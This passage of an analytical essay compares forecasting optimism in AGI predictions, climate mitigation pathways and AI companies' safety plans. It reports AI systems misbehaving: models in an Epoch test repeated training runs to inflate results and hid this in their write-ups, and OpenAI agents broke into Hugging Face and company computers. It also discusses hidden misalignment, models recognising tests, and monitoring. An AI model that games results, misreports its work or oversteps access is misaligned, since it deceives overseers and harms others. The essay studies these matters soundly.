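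Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that this comparison was based on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently mistaken a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority for one recording whether the forecaster was an expert. The lifetime test doesn't depend on that column. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, still cites both findings.

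Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's background. AGI was 10 to 25 years away in 54% of predictions by researchers working specifically on it, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of those by people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The data are sparse, but they resemble Tichy's finding that people closest to the work are the most optimistic. AI Impacts suspects that this is partly because people are usually optimistic about projects and partly because of selection, since someone who expects AGI in 15 years has more reason to work on it than someone who expects it in 100.

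"Optimistic" here only means expecting AI soon, which is bad news to a forecaster who fears AI. AI has also advanced so quickly since then that the early dates may prove more accurate than the late ones.

### Surveys on wanted and expected uses of AI

AI Impacts suggested testing for wishful thinking more directly by checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years. Each person rated a random 15 of them on six-point scales. The questions included how likely each development was and whether it would be positive or negative, "assuming this development comes true".

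Experts who rated AI developments more positively also tended to think them more likely, with a correlation of 0.39. Among the public, the correlation was only 0.04 and not significant. The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance.

Comparing the developments instead of the people gives a weaker result. The experts tended to expect the developments they rated more positively, but the correlation of 0.27 only just reached statistical significance. For the public, the correlation was 0.05 and not significant. With only 71 developments, chance could easily explain the difference between 0.27 and 0.05. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) also reports the public's null result, but it uses the same 1,100 people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

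The average ratings, converted to a scale from −100 to +100, show how loosely wanting and expecting were connected.

| Within ten years, AI... | Experts: likely | Experts: positive | Public: likely | Public: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +91 | −92 | +68 | −66 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +79 | +61 | +47 | +16 |
| makes our society more sustainable | +32 | +67 | −3 | +8 |
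| acts according to moral concepts | +11 | +46 | −32 | −14 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | −51 | +18 | −46 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −81 | −20 | −43 |

Of the 71 developments, the experts rated criminal misuse both the most likely and the worst. They rated a more sustainable society the most positive, but thought it only slightly more likely than the average development, which scored +25 for likelihood. Even if desire affected their answers, they still expected developments they considered bad.

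Experts and the public agreed that losing control of AI would be bad, but the experts thought it unlikely and the public thought it fairly likely. Wishful thinking could have made the experts too hopeful. The experts may also know more about the technology, or the public may have seen more films about rogue machines. The survey results aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

The public's null result doesn't rule out an effect of desire either. Members of the public thought the developments slightly more likely if they saw AI as more beneficial, but also if they saw it as riskier. Perhaps people who think AI is powerful expect more from it, both good and bad. The two tendencies could offset each other in the overall rating of how positive a development is, hiding a small effect of desire.

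The survey has other limitations. The ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't show whether the experts were overconfident. The researchers found the experts through their own contacts, published papers and conference lists. Of the 119 experts, 77 were from Germany and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI.

### Surveys that could separate the explanations

The simplest improvement would be to ask experts how likely various developments are within the next year or two, record how much they want each one, and check which ones happen. Suppose that developments given a 70% chance happened 70% of the time when the experts felt neutral about them, but only 50% of the time when the experts wanted them. The experts would then have been too optimistic about the developments they wanted, and superior knowledge couldn't explain that error. The cause might still be something other than desire, such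 as having thought more about those developments.

Researchers could test whether expectations also affect desires by giving a random half of a panel a genuine new report showing that a method is harder to apply than people had thought. If those experts then rated the method as both less likely to work and less desirable, at least part of the usual correlation would come from beliefs influencing desires.

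A funder with more good proposals than money could run a third test by choosing among them by lottery. The winners would have a new stake in their approach but, on average, no better evidence for it than the losers. Soon after the draw, before anyone starts work, the funder could ask both groups how likely their own approach is to succeed in a project run by somebody else. If the winners gave higher estimates, the most likely reason would be their new stake.

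## Climate pathways worked back from a temperature target

Climate policy probably has the longest public record of using normative scenarios on a large scale. Modellers set a limit on global warming, work back to the emissions cuts that would meet it, and publish the results for governments. The best-known limit, 1.5°C, can no longer be met without a substantial overshoot, so we can compare the scenarios with what happened.

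### How modellers make a pathway

A mitigation pathway is a course of global emissions over time that keeps warming below a chosen limit. Modellers first convert the limit into a carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit. Because it is uncertain how strongly the climate will respond, each budget comes with a probability of staying below the limit. For example, *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues, 2024) uses a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes from 2018 onwards, which gives slightly more than a 66% chance of staying below 2°C.

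Modellers then enter the budget into an integrated assessment model, a computer model of the world's economy, energy use and land. In the standard version, every country charges the same rising price for carbon emissions, and the model calculates the cheapest mix of technologies that stays within the budget. The modellers publish this mix and its emissions as a pathway.

If the model finds a route, the limit is compatible with the model's assumptions about costs, technology and policy. This is useful to know because models sometimes find no route. But those assumptions include cooperation by every government, so finding a route is no evidence that governments will cooperate. The 66% is only the chance that warming stays below 2°C if emissions follow the pathway. If there is a 10% chance that they do, the chance of meeting the limit in this way is under 7%.

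The number of pathways doesn't measure how likely an outcome is either. The sixth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, included 97 pathways that limited warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. Researchers could have produced twice as many by running their models more times.

### How carbon removal entered the models

*The politics of anticipation* (Beck and Mahony, 2018) describes how the IPCC came to use scenarios that start from an end point. Its earlier scenarios were "plausible alternative futures", stories about how societies might develop without any climate policy. In 2007, experts planning a new set decided to begin with how much extra heat the atmosphere would trap in 2100, measured in watts per square metre.

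Scientists disagreed about whether the lowest pathway should end at 2.9 or 2.6 watts per square metre. Only one modelling group had produced a 2.6 pathway, and its creators doubted that it was technically feasible. But some scientists argued that leaving it out would be a political choice, since nobody would assess that future or the policies needed to reach it. A committee checked the pathway's logic and calculations, other modelling teams reproduced it, and it became part of the official set as RCP2.6.

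All four new versions relied on the same largely untested technology, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), so they were not independent evidence that the pathway could happen. In BECCS, power stations burn crops that absorbed carbon dioxide as they grew, and operators capture the carbon dioxide released and bury it. The new scenarios had to be technically sound and reproducible. Beck and Mahony suggest that BECCS might never have entered the older ones, which had to be socially plausible.

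*The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) explains why the models used so much BECCS. The models often assume perfect knowledge of future technologies and give less weight to future costs. Suppose avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $50, and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that $200 counts as about $17 today. Both options have the same effect on a budget for total emissions, so removal is the cheaper solution. A cautious planner would consider the risk that removal won't work, but a model that assumes perfect knowledge of the future leaves that risk out.

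Anderson and Peters examined 76 scenarios that were likely to keep warming below 2°C. The remaining carbon budget was 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 15 to 30 years of emissions at the 2016 rate, and many scenarios removed a comparable amount. They typically needed an area one to two times the size of India for energy crops. Many also had bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) working on a large scale as soon as 2030, though only one large demonstration plant existed in 2016. Modellers generally reported net emissions, which unintentionally hid how much removal they had assumed.

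An alignment plan has a similar weakness if it relies on a method that nobody has made work yet and schedules it so late that nobody has to demonstrate it now.

### Whether the promise of removal delayed cuts

Anderson and Peters called this reliance on carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble". If removal works as modelled, delaying some emissions cuts causes only a small, temporary overshoot. If it fails, the world has lost time it could have used to cut emissions, and temperatures rise rapidly. They recommended researching carbon removal but basing policy on the premise that it will not work at scale.

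Defenders of carbon removal compared it to a life preserver thrown to a drowning person, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *Responses to* (2016). The comparison is a good argument for developing carbon removal, which Anderson and Peters also supported, but a poor one for relying on it, because a person who has been thrown a life preserver may still drown.

Lackner (2016), in *The promise of negative emissions*, made the stronger objection that Anderson and Peters had given no evidence that faith in carbon removal had slowed progress on emissions. Governments had other reasons to delay, such as cost and opposition from voters. Markusson, McLaren and Tyfield (2018), in *Towards a cultural political economy of mitigation deterrence by negative emissions technologies*, also wrote that it is hard to tell whether the prospect of removal is delaying emissions cuts.

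### Screening the pathways

Later researchers tried to find out which pathways could credibly happen. Warszawski, Kriegler and colleagues (2021), in *All options, not silver bullets, needed to limit global warming to 1.5°C*, took 50 of the 1.5°C scenarios from a 2018 IPCC report and checked how heavily each relied on five kinds of measure. They used the research literature to set two limits for each kind. They called reliance up to the lower limit "reasonable", between the two limits "challenging", and above the higher limit "speculative".

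| Measure in 2050 | Reasonable up to | Speculative above |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide removed and stored underground | 3 billion tonnes a year | 7 billion tonnes a year |
| Carbon dioxide removed by forests, soils and farmland | 2.5 billion tonnes a year | 8.6 billion tonnes a year |
| Cut in carbon emitted per unit of energy since 2018 | 75% | 93% |
| Cut in energy demand since 2018 | 0% | 40% |
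| Cut in methane emissions since 2018 | 54% | 67% |

None of the 50 scenarios stayed within the reasonable limits on all five measures, and only 22 avoided speculative levels on all five. Scenarios most often overused underground storage, which only 10 kept at a reasonable level. One of the IPCC's illustrative pathways stored 16.1 billion tonnes a year, more than twice the speculative limit. One of the 22 used no underground storage and instead cut energy demand by 40%, which is right at the edge of speculative.

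Other experts would set the limits differently, and Warszawski and colleagues considered politics only where the literature had already allowed for it. But the method is easy to copy. Someone comparing AI success plans could list what the plans all rely on, such as years of delay or the amount of safety research AI systems must do, set a limit for each before reading the plans, and count how many plans stay within the limits.

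Bertram and colleagues added a simplified form of politics to eight models by capping each region's carbon price and speed of emissions cuts according to how effective its governments were. These caps lowered the most ambitious scenarios' chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C from about 50% to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model and assumptions. Limits on technology mattered much less. The standard pathways therefore seem to have been more unrealistic about governments than about the technologies Anderson and Peters had criticised.

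Even the lower figures are estimates of conditional success, since they assume that every government tries as hard as its institutions allow.

The *Hamburg Climate Futures Outlook*, by the University of Hamburg's CLICCS research group, asks whether societies are actually moving towards the goal. Its first edition, in 2021, counted a future as plausible if the evidence gave reason to expect it "with appreciable probability". According to CLICCS's *Key Findings*, six of the ten social forces examined, including regulation, lawsuits and fossil fuel divestment, supported deep cuts in emissions by 2050, but too weakly to bring them about. Consumption patterns and companies' responses worked against the cuts, and the researchers could not assess protests or journalism. They concluded that warming in 2100 below about 1.7°C or above about 4.9°C was not plausible, so their method excluded very pessimistic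 futures as well as hopeful ones.

The second edition, CLICCS's *The plausibility of a 1.5°C limit to global warming* (2023), treats what the IPCC calls "feasible" as merely possible. It warns against "mistaking desirability for plausibility", as in hoping that social tipping points will suddenly speed up emissions cuts when nobody has explained what would trigger them. It concludes that the 1.5°C goal is not plausible, but that staying well below 2°C could become plausible.

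CLICCS does not assign probabilities to social change because it considers some events impossible to predict. This avoids false precision, but it leaves "plausible" and "not plausible" equally hard to turn into numbers.

*Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C* (Pielke, 2026) uses a simpler screen, keeping only scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term projections. The median warming in 2100 across these scenarios is 2.1°C. This approach comes closer to a forecast, but it risks excluding scenarios in which people deliberately break with the trend. Lovins made the same complaint about energy planners.

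### Where the 1.5°C target stands

In November 2025, the research institute Climate Analytics (2025) wrote that the world would very likely reach 1.5°C of warming by the early 2030s. In October 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) said that the opportunity to stay within 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot "has been lost".

UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), presents a new scenario in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and has about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C or below by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035. If governments carried out their new national pledges in full, emissions would fall by 11–15%. Current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100.

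UNEP's 2025 report had still compared the pledges with a 1.5°C scenario in which emissions started falling in 2020. The more ambitious version of the pledges would leave 2035 emissions 25 billion tonnes above that scenario, but 16 billion tonnes above the new one. The gap shrank without any country promising more, because the new scenario starts later and allows more warming. A reader who followed only the size of the gap could mistake this for progress.

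The new scenario is also behind schedule. It assumes strict action from 2025, but the climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were still rising that year. He also notes that the scenario stays within defined feasibility limits, so UNEP has adopted a form of screening. Even so, a return to 1.5°C by 2100 would mean much less warming than the Hamburg researchers considered plausible in 2021.

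### The case for the pathways

Modellers can fairly reply that they never predicted success. According to Beck and Mahony, the modellers openly acknowledged RCP2.6's critical assumptions about technology, institutions and politics. In its 2018 report, the IPCC declined to make an "absolute statement" about whether its scenarios were feasible. Beck and Mahony accept that modellers try to explain the limits of their work and that these explanations often get lost before they reach users. But they cite IPCC representatives who admitted that an earlier report had not been fully transparent about carbon removal.

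The latest scenarios for climate models have clearer labels, so readers can see which ones describe a target. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) proposes high scenarios to explore severe risks, medium ones based on current policy, and low ones that match international agreements.

The older pathways may also have helped to change policy. RCP2.6 gave negotiators evidence that 2°C was still technically feasible, which informed the Paris Agreement of 2015. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) reports that projected warming has since fallen from 3.6°C to about 2.6°C, though with little or no progress in the last four years. It credits the agreement for the fall, but cheaper solar power would have cut emissions anyway, so we can't tell how much the agreement contributed, let alone the pathways.

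Scenarios have been too pessimistic about some things. UNEP says that since 2015 solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. Bertram and colleagues note that prominent earlier modelling found that staying below 2°C would require every country to take part from 2010. That didn't happen, but in their models rapid technological progress kept the goal within reach.

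In 2026, climate modellers also lowered their highest scenario for warming in 2100 from 4.6°C to 3.3°C. Aris (2026) explains in *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* that the old scenario wrongly assumed coal use would grow and renewables would be expensive. Wishful thinking can't explain a worst case that was too pessimistic. Modellers may find it hard to foresee which technologies will succeed.

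### What readers believed

RCP2.6 shows that a conditional pathway can influence policy for years while many of its users overlook the conditions. Anderson and Peters wrote that policymakers, and many academics, did not understand how much carbon removal the models assumed. Reynolds (2018), in *The Politics and Governance of Negative Emissions Technologies*, wrote that many people took the IPCC's scenarios as proof that the temperature goal was feasible if leaders had the political will.

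These are reports from informed observers, who did not ask policymakers for probabilities. Someone who thinks a goal is feasible with enough political will may still expect governments to fail. Signing the Paris Agreement doesn't show what a government expected either, since a government might sign to put pressure on others even if it expects to miss the target.

The failure to stay within 1.5°C is also weak evidence that officials were overconfident, since an official who gave the goal a 10% chance in 2015 should have expected it to fail. Even if we knew that officials had been too hopeful, we would need to compare those who had seen the pathways with similar officials who had not to learn whether the pathways were responsible.

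Simplified accounts can also make a goal look less achievable. In its 2026 report, UNEP still aims to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100, but the headline of *Climate* (2026), an article from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, calls the 1.5°C goal "no longer viable".

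## AI companies' safety plans: stated assumptions and what followed

AI companies can carry out much of their own safety plans, whereas climate modellers write pathways that governments may not follow. This makes it easier to compare what the companies planned with what they did.

In late 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote a post on behalf of his colleagues Yudkowsky and Soares praising OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for publishing its alignment plan. They disagreed with the plan, but thought writing one down forces a project to state its crucial assumptions and helps it notice when one of them fails. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, though Yudkowsky had the impression that neither had one. All three companies have since published enough for outsiders to check their plans.

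An optimistic assumption doesn't prove that a plan's writers are biased. They may have good evidence for it, or may be planning for the cases in which their work could make a difference. Repeatedly postponed dates, a plan with no fallback, and a risk estimate that outsiders reject after seeing the same data would each be better evidence of bias.

### Five plans compared

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a programme to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. Anthropic's "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) plans for alignment turning out to be easy, hard or impossible. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic, published "The Checklist" in 2024 as his personal view. He starts from a future in which the arrival of superhuman AI has gone well and lists what a company like Anthropic would have to do to get there. Google DeepMind's "An Approach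 to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (2025) lists its assumptions. In October 2025, OpenAI set two dated targets for automating AI research, and its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on the company's progress.

| Plan | Wanted end state | Main assumptions | Stated chance of success | If it fails | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023 | The core problems of aligning superintelligence solved by mid-2027 | An AI about as able as a person can do alignment research, and people can make sure it is aligned | None, but "optimistic" | OpenAI hopes its findings will help others plan | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 |
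| Core Views, 2023 | Advanced AI that is safe, however hard that proves | Safety researchers need access to the most capable models | None | Warn the world and try to halt dangerous development | Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own, then delayed one model |
| The Checklist, 2024 | Superhuman AI arrives without a catastrophe | The company stays near the frontier, and AI does much of the later safety work | None | Be ready to pause or withdraw models | AI now speeds up Anthropic's research considerably |
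| Google DeepMind's approach, 2025 | AGI without severe harm from misuse or misalignment | Current methods continue, and progress comes without big jumps | None | Monitoring and access limits that should work even if the model is misaligned | The plan has no deadline to check |
| OpenAI's research targets, 2025 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028, under human supervision | Alignment and safety work can keep up, which OpenAI says it cannot take for granted | None | Slow or stop development | OpenAI says it met its first target, and it paused some training for two weeks |

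None of the plans gives a probability of success, so nobody can score them as forecasts. "Optimistic" is no more precise than "plausible".

### Superalignment

Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers. OpenAI expected this to stop working once systems became much smarter than the people judging them. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to multiply its work and align more capable systems step by step.

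First, OpenAI would have to align the automated researcher. It planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. It would then train misaligned models to check that its tests caught the worst problems.

OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and didn't guarantee success. It was optimistic because early experiments were promising, ways to measure progress were improving, and many of the problems could be studied in existing models. Its standard for solving the problem included convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that it was solved. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027.

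The team lasted about ten months and published some research, including a study of whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its work into other research groups. Longterm Wiki records Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never got it.

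The wording of that promise would have made it hard to enforce. OpenAI spread the 20% over four years without a schedule, so it could have planned to provide most of the computing power near the end. The promise was also based on the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that total had doubled every year, the promised amount would have been 1.25% of the total by 2027.

Superalignment failed because OpenAI stopped carrying it out, so its end is little evidence of whether the method would have worked. A careful reader in 2023 could have thought the method had a fair chance of working and still doubted that a company under commercial pressure would fund it for four years.

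OpenAI also looks unlikely to meet the original goal on time by another route. In September 2026, ten months before the deadline, it wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without human help.

### The September 2026 target

When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the research targets in October 2025, he warned that the company might totally fail to meet them. The first target was an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On September 6, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached this goal. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

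By mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people give agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also reported that agents' success rates had generally risen since January. However, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This fits the definition, which allows for human direction. But agents needed more help with complex tasks, so they probably needed even more with tasks lasting several days.

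By its own account, OpenAI met its target on time, whereas most students in the thesis study missed their forecast dates. But one target is limited evidence, and OpenAI both defined the goal and judged whether it had met it. The goal also concerned AI's capabilities, not its safety. OpenAI has a date of March 2028 for its automated researcher but gives no date by which it expects to know how to align it.

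### Planning for easy and hard cases

Anthropic's "Core Views" describes three broad scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are mostly enough and the main dangers come from people misusing AI. In the intermediate one, preventing a catastrophe takes a lot of research, but that research can succeed. In the pessimistic one, nobody can reliably control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic's role would then be to gather evidence of the danger and warn the world, so that governments and others could prevent the development of such systems.

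Anthropic's plan avoids the mistake of preparing only for worlds where success is possible. The company wrote that it should act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. But it did not say how much evidence would be enough, or what kind, so two people could read the same test results and disagree about which scenario they were in.

Bowman's checklist is a clear example of backcasting. It requires early on that the company keep up with the most capable AI, because safety researchers need access to it. In the chapter that follows a period of preparation, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI does much of the remaining safety research. The wider safety community's plan in 2024 relied on similar steps. Bowman also wanted Anthropic to prepare for an indefinite pause, which he acknowledged could threaten the company's survival.

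Google DeepMind's researchers make five assumptions:

1. Developers keep building AI in roughly the current way.
2. AI can surpass human ability.
3. Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, and it could be soon.
4. AI may speed up its own development.
5. AI does not suddenly become much more capable without a matching increase in inputs such as computing power and research effort.

The fifth assumption, that progress will be smooth relative to research effort, matters most because it allows researchers to test their methods on weaker systems and find the flaws before the stakes become too high. Progress could still be very fast by the calendar if AI multiplies the amount of research. A safety team that needs six months to test each new level of ability can keep up when a new level arrives once a year but not when one arrives every three months, even though neither case involves a sudden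 jump.

These plans are harder than Superalignment to accuse of wishful thinking, because each describes what to do if its hopes are disappointed.

### Whether AI can do the alignment research

Several of these plans rely on AI to help with alignment. In 2023, OpenAI wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, and in 2026 it wrote that an automated AI researcher could also be an alignment researcher. For this to work, AI must become good enough at research before it becomes too dangerous to use, and people must be able to tell good alignment research from bad. Companies must also be willing to spend their AI's time on alignment.

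Speeding up all research equally may not be enough. Suppose that at today's pace researchers will need six years to solve alignment and four years to build superintelligence. If AI doubles the speed of both, alignment will take three years and superintelligence two, so alignment will still come too late. If AI doubles the speed of alignment research while companies keep capabilities research at today's pace, alignment will be ready a year early. Relying on AI to speed up alignment research therefore works best if companies also slow capabilities research, or if AI turns out to be better at alignment than at other research.

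*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI can do a whole research project by itself. Epoch asked two models to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a method that people had recently invented, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

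OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after accounting for how much its technique slowed training. This improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, newer models probably trained on the human paper, also fell short of the human result. Astra scored highest, but it did so by partly rebuilding the human method without mentioning it.

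For alignment, the models' write-ups are more worrying than their scores. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs, so that a useless method would sometimes look good by luck. According to their records, both recognised that this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye say it's unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion.

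Epoch's researchers could catch these errors because they had a numerical score and a human result to compare it with. Alignment researchers often have neither. If an AI reports a new method for preventing deception and a system trained with it passes every test, the method may work, or the system may just have learned to pass the tests. Misleading write-ups about alignment research would therefore be harder to detect and could do more damage.

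*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* discusses a July 2026 experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which AI agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

These tests are small. Epoch used a single human invention as its comparison, and Kirgis and colleagues used two papers. The invention and both papers concerned AI research in general. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

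Evidence from inside a company is more favourable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times.

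These findings can be consistent because METR estimated what people and AI achieve together, while Epoch tested AI alone. An AI that can't finish a project alone can still halve the time a good researcher needs for it. *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2026, reports that AI systems now write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

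The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the assumption, in which AI greatly speeds up research that people direct. That speedup would help with safety work that is mostly engineering, such as building monitoring tools and running many tests. The evidence gives much less support to the version in Superalignment, in which AI solves problems that people cannot. METR's figure measures how fast models are becoming more capable, so it doesn't show that alignment research has sped up as much.

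### The promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. In October 2024, it revised how the policy defined dangerous abilities and the safeguards they required, but kept the basic promise.

In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticizes version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from early 2026, because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't provide enough assurance about the risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

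A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and its rivals continue, dangerous AI may arrive almost as soon, with less careful people in charge. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it hoped its policy would lead other companies and governments to adopt similar rules. Few made commitments as strict, so either Anthropic was too hopeful about others' cooperation or it made a promise without fully considering the consequences of keeping it alone.

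Anthropic did later slow down voluntarily. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks very substantial given that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

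Outside forecasters thought the delay would matter much less. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay, but the AI Futures Project's modeling suggested that delaying one model by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because smaller experiments would continue.

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and others compromised OpenAI's own research computers. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its controls. In August, it placed further security restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. OpenAI's figures show that the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but researchers moved most of it to other models,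 which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI paused after an incident, and Anthropic delayed for a planned period to meet a new standard. Each company gave something up, so neither was simply ignoring the possibility of failure. But Anthropic had originally promised to wait until its safeguards were good enough, however long that took, which is much harder than waiting six weeks.

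Amodei has also changed what would make Anthropic stop. According to "Core Views", Anthropic had to allow for the pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence against it. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. If the evidence is unclear, Anthropic should be cautious under the first rule but can continue development under the second.

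### What outside reviewers accepted

Anthropic now publishes reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A company that only wanted reassuring conclusions would be unlikely to raise its estimate.

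One of the main claims behind the "low" risk conclusion in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, a review of how the current models were trained, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic considers each line weaker than the overall conclusion. Experience with earlier models, for example, makes such misalignment only "unlikely".

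Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if the same mistake wouldn't undermine them all. Suppose a model initially has a 30% chance of being misaligned, and there are four pieces of reassuring evidence, each half as likely to appear if the model is misaligned as if it isn't. If the four pieces are independent, they reduce the chance to about 3%. If a model that hides its goals well would produce all four, they count as one piece and reduce the chance only to about 18%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which is a possible shared cause of the reassuring evidence.

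In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on trust in Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

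The outsiders therefore accepted the estimate but not most of the reasons for it. This matters for a long-term plan because more capable models won't have the same limited ability, though they might still be well aligned. If METR is right, the same methods could produce a much less reassuring estimate within a year or two.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They had the internal version of the report but no other private information. Anthropic had the right to block or censor the review but made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

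METR disagreed more strongly about the pace of AI research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered an earlier report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low in February 2026. By November, METR had much more access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

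Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic crosses this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thought Anthropic had crossed it. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

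METR had access to much of the same data as Anthropic and saw more acceleration than Anthropic had reported. This is the best evidence of bias in these plans, but it isn't decisive. METR called its estimate uncertain and wrote that much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so nobody else can check whose interpretation is better.

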